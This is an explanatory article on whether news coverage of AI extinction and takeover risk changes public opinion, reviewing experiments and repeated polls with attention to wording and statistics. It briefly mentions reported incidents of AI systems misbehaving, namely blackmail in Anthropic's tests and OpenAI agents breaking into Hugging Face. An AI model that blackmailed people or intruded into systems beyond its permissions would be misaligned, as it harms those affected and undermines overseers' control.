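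These effects are small. An average rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and nobody else changing. The rise on the ten-point scale is proportionally even smaller, at about 3% of the scale's length compared with 6% or 7% on the five-point scale.

Some of the evidence is weak because Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses. They registered 69 in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for the number of tests. Of the effects in the table, only the two from the first experiment and the rise of 0.25 in the third held up well.

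The study mainly tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The second experiment gave this some support, since readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms lower, but the third and largest experiment did not repeat that result. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, and people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts this as evidence about individuals but points out that extinction stories could still affect what governments fund and regulate.

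People can also rate a risk higher without being afraid of it. The questions were about how likely participants thought AI was to cause various problems. The second experiment included a question about feelings towards AI, but the article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Participants gave existential harm about the same impact score as immediate harm, although existential harm could mean everyone's death. This suggests that many of them did not dwell on what they were rating.

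People also rarely read five extinction headlines at once. At the rate such stories appeared up to 2024, a regular reader of AI news might have needed months to come across five. The experiments do not show whether the effect lasts that long, or even until the next day.

### Longer warnings and neutral wording

A more recent experiment used longer and more alarming texts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people in the United States a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on its blackmail tests. The participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

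Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, as the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for a change, and even a small change can have a very large Bayes factor.

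The result that matters most for takeover stories was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked participants whether people might lose control of AI, but used different statements before and after the reading. The earlier statements were fairly mild, for example that AI can influence people's opinions. The later ones were stronger, for example that humans may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. Fewer people would normally agree with the stronger statements, which could have hidden a rise in the fear of losing control.

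In the main experiment, the other 718 participants read neutral articles on language models or recommendation systems, in versions that differed only in how human the technology sounded. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most answers.

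This is a reason not to assume that a word like "rogue" has a large effect on readers by itself. What a story reports may matter more. But Hou and colleagues chose calm explanatory articles for this part of the study, and a headline in which an agent "escapes" implies a motive as well as a human-like action. Participants also read the material only once, whereas newspaper readers may see the same expression for years.

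*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested favourable and unfavourable news articles about robots that work beside people in factories. The slant strongly affected how readers rated the articles, especially their emotional reaction. Readers therefore notice a slant, but they may not carry the emotion over to the technology, because a person can find an article gloomy and still be happy to work with the robot.

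### A lecture at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026, and found much larger changes. At the event, Nate Soares, one of the two researchers behind the LADbible headline about a robot army, gave a 13-minute talk on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

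Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Both figures are correct. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. The median is the middle person's answer when all the answers are put in order, so it jumps by 20 points when that answer moves to the next range. Of the people surveyed, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

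People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This makes sense, because an argument has more effect on somebody who has not heard it before, but the groups are too small to give reliable percentages.

The study is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% typical of AI researchers. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised their estimates. The study had no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to agree with the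 speaker. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own lecture. Still, the study suggests that an hour of argument can change interested people's estimates more than a few headlines change those of a general sample.

### Polls that repeat a question

Polls cover far more people, but pollsters ask most questions only once. Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics, calls comparable opinion data on AI over long periods "rare". Repeating a question in the same words years later at least rules out new wording as the cause of any change in the answers.

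| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
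| Annenberg: oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* comes closest to measuring the fear in takeover stories. Concern rose by 19 percentage points among American liberals in about three years but hardly changed among conservatives. The two surveys were too far apart to show whether the rise was gradual, followed the Hugging Face break-in, or came within days of the extinction warnings.

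Pew's question is broader, but its more frequent surveys give some idea of when concern grew. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes concern as having grown over the years, though most of the growth came early. Fewer than 40% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 2022, but by the summer of 2023 the figure was 52%. It was 52% again in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.

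The jump is consistent with the idea that coverage increases fear. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the number of articles about AI multiplied, and in May 2023 hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. But ChatGPT also gave millions of people their first direct experience of such a system, so the coverage is only one possible cause. The flat line afterwards is harder to explain if frightening stories steadily increase fear, because the total did not visibly change with either the blackmail headlines or the supposed plot on Moltbook.

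The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed about 1,300 adults in each of two waves in 2026. Most took part in both, so the results mainly compare the same people's answers at two points. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the center's report, found that the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years fell from 42% to 39%. The margin of error on that change is nearly five points, so it is best read as no change.

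The alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model and the banks came between the survey's two waves, so a large effect of that coverage on general pessimism should have appeared in the results. A small effect could have gone undetected, and the survey had no questions about banks or takeovers. The second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and well before the September warnings.

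### What the partisan split implies

YouGov's figures differ between liberals and conservatives, although both groups lived through the same three years of coverage. This does not fit the simplest account of media influence, in which more frightening stories make everyone more afraid.

The account could still be right if liberals had seen many more of these stories, but the available counts give little support to that idea. Up to late 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in a slightly larger share of their articles on AI's harms than left-leaning outlets did. However, these figures cover only what outlets published, which may differ from what liberals and conservatives read.

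It seems more likely that people react differently to the same warning depending on whom they trust. President Trump wants AI to develop quickly and dismisses fears of extinction, and his supporters may have adopted his view. Liberals may have grown more suspicious of AI because they associate it with his administration or with technology billionaires. There is no direct evidence here for either explanation, but under either one, coverage could have a real effect on one group and almost none on the other. Some of the change could also come from people who describe their politics differently than they did in 2023.

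Democrats and Republicans differed more over how serious AI's risks are than over AI in general. In a poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country.

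Other research has found little or no divide. Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 worries about AI, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Age, sex and similar characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences between people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) designed a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. Their paper is dated March 2026, so the American divide over extreme risks may be quite new.

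### The polls of autumn 2026

Several American pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after the extinction warnings. Their headline figures look similar, but the questions were very different.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | Mid-September | The risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News | 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
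| Quinnipiac | 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | The speed of AI's development | 64% said "too fast" |

The wording of Quinnipiac's question helps explain why its total of 73% is the highest. The question refers to "future" systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, so people could say they were concerned even if they thought the threat was unlikely. The headline total also combines people who are very concerned (38%) with those who are only somewhat concerned.

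Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also made people choose between two dangers, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. A newspaper could therefore report from the same survey either that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival or that one-third are more concerned about AI agents than about people misusing AI. The second figure is a closer measure of the fear of a takeover, although some of the 52% presumably fear agents too.

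The questions about likelihood give lower figures. In a poll from early summer, 27% of American voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Without changing her opinion, a woman who thinks the chance is 10%, the bottom of Evan Hubinger's range, could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, tell POLITICO that she sees a moderate risk, and say that extinction is unlikely.

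Some people use "concerned" to say how much an outcome worries them now, and others use it to say how bad the outcome would be if it happened. Almost anyone would be concerned about human extinction in the second sense.

Naming AI may raise the figure too. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Technology includes AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so at least as many people should be concerned about it as about AI alone. Yet in September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI. Opinion may have changed in those six months, but a specific danger that has been in the news is also easier to picture than a general one.

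CBS asked about harm, which need not mean extinction or a lasting loss of control. The full headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. AP-NORC's question, about the speed of AI development, is even broader. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them that his biggest concern was self-driving trucks taking his job, and he could answer "too fast" without having thought about a takeover.

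The press then based new frightening stories on some of these results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described POLITICO's result fairly, rounding it to about two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), published by Futurism, went well beyond the same poll. The poll asked about the size of a risk, and someone can see a moderate risk of an earthquake without being terrified of one.

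### Concern without priority

The Argument, an American magazine, ran the poll in which 27% thought extinction likely. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. When asked for their two most important issues, only 6% named AI. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI off their list.

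If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% did so without naming AI as a leading issue, then about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4% of voters named AI but did not think extinction likely, which is roughly 5% of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the gap between 7% and 5% may mean nothing. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether people treated it as a leading issue.

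The headline's "don't care" is too strong. Each voter had only two choices, and someone struggling to pay rent can care about extinction and still put the cost of living first. Some people may also think politicians can do nothing about AI. Others may have agreed that extinction was likely without much thought, as people often do with survey statements they have never considered.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least. The paper suggests that existential risk mobilizes people less because they avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see no link between extinction and their own lives.

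Chapman University's annual survey of American fears seems to show otherwise. AI entered its top ten for the first time in October 2026, when 51.9% of people feared AI's effects, according to Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026). Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that more people were afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money.

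However, this ranking doesn't measure which fears matter most to people. Chapman asks people how afraid they are of each item on a long list, without making them choose between items, and then ranks the items by the share of people who are afraid. Suppose that 52 people in a hundred are fairly afraid of AI, and 50 are extremely afraid that someone they love will die. AI would rank higher, even if all hundred thought a death in the family would be worse.

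Tangermann (2026) is headlined "Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer", but the survey item was about a loved one becoming seriously ill and did not mention cancer. The headline also implies that respondents compared the two fears, which none of them did. Chapman's AI question concerned politics and the economy, so a high score is weak evidence that people fear machines will seize power.

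The two surveys are therefore compatible. About half of Americans say they are afraid of some effect of AI when a pollster brings it up, but few choose AI when they have to pick the issues that matter most. If agenda-setting explains the difference, a month of heavy coverage should change the second answer more than the first. The Argument's poll came three months before the extinction warnings, so repeating its question would test this directly.

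### Jobs, privacy and data centres

Many people have reasons to dislike AI that are unrelated to a takeover. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before, though overall concern about AI was flat over the same period.

In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Among people aged 30 to 49, the figure was 44%. In the summer, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm employment. But in the spring, 57% of the same people had said that AI would help medical research.

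Data centres are the clearest case of a worry with a separate cause. Opposition to building them nearby rose by 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. Residents can object to the noise, electricity bills or water use whatever they think about superintelligence. If pollsters ask only whether people are "concerned about AI", they may count these residents alongside people who fear extinction.

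Fear of AI also varies with how much people use it, but surveys differ on the direction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Chapman also found less fear among daily users, according to the Japanese-language カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). But an earlier YouGov survey about the end of humanity found more concern among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never did (37%).

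The findings may disagree because the questions differ. Someone who uses AI every day can find it helpful and still worry about what its abilities will lead to. Age may also be part of the explanation, since younger people use AI more and are more pessimistic about it. These figures don't show that using AI changes anyone's mind, because people who distrust it have a reason to avoid it. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that only 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones.

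### Worry in other countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of warnings.

Comparisons between countries raise the same problem as comparisons between users and non-users. Gallup has found that people worry more in wealthy countries where many use AI, but these countries also have more office jobs that AI could replace, more news about AI, and more to lose from upheaval, so the worry may not come from using AI. South Korea is also an exception to the pattern. It is rich and has adopted AI quickly, but in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans.

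A country's own stories about technology may also affect how much its people fear AI. The Royal Society's contrast between *The Terminator* and the friendly robots of Japanese comics suggests there would be less fear in East Asia. South Korea's single low figure is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with the South Korean government and industry having presented AI as the country's route to prosperity.

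### Distress and changed lives

People can easily report concern in a survey without being afraid in the ordinary sense. Fear keeps people awake, makes them unhappy, or leads them to put off having children or saving for a pension. None of the results described here measures these effects. Annenberg did ask about mental health, and 48% expected AI to harm it, but that is a prediction about the technology, not a measure of whether respondents were losing sleep.

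Jacob Coxon remarked that some of his colleagues had changed their plans and looked at buying rural property, but they are a handful of people who build AI and do not depend on newspapers for their view of it. To learn whether coverage distresses ordinary readers, researchers would have to use standard measures of anxiety and repeat them weeks after people read it.

### Coverage as a cause

The experiments indicate that warnings about extinction raise people's estimates of the risk, at least briefly. Whether the warnings change concern about other harms is less clear. The polls don't contradict these findings, but they cannot show how much of the public's concern comes from the press, partly because concern can also drive coverage. People who are already worried click on frightening stories, and editors who see the clicks commission more of them.

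A better study would interview the same people before and after a burst of coverage and record what each of them had read. Suppose concern rose from 50% to 60% among people who followed the September warnings, and from 40% to 46% among people who missed them. The second group's six-point rise would reflect everything else going on, so the coverage would account for the other four points of the first group's ten-point rise. Even this estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and people who follow the news closely may differ in many ways from people who do not. Annenberg already has a suitable group, since it kept 93% of its respondents from one wave to the next, but it asked them how much they had heard about AI without asking what they had heard.

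Quinnipiac's polls allow a rough comparison. In both March and September 2026, they asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The result hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. The break-in and the warnings together therefore did little to change that answer, although Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found views worsening by March. But most people would not expect an extinction risk to show up in their daily lives, and YouGov's September poll on the seriousness of AI's risks found that concern was rising quickly.

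Real incidents make the question harder still, because almost everyone who knows about the Hugging Face break-in learned of it from the news. A reader who became more worried after an accurate report was responding to the event as well as the coverage. A rise in concern alone is therefore not evidence that the press misled anyone. To show that it did, researchers would have to compare people who read an accurate account with people who read that the agents had "gone rogue", and ask both groups what they believed had happened.
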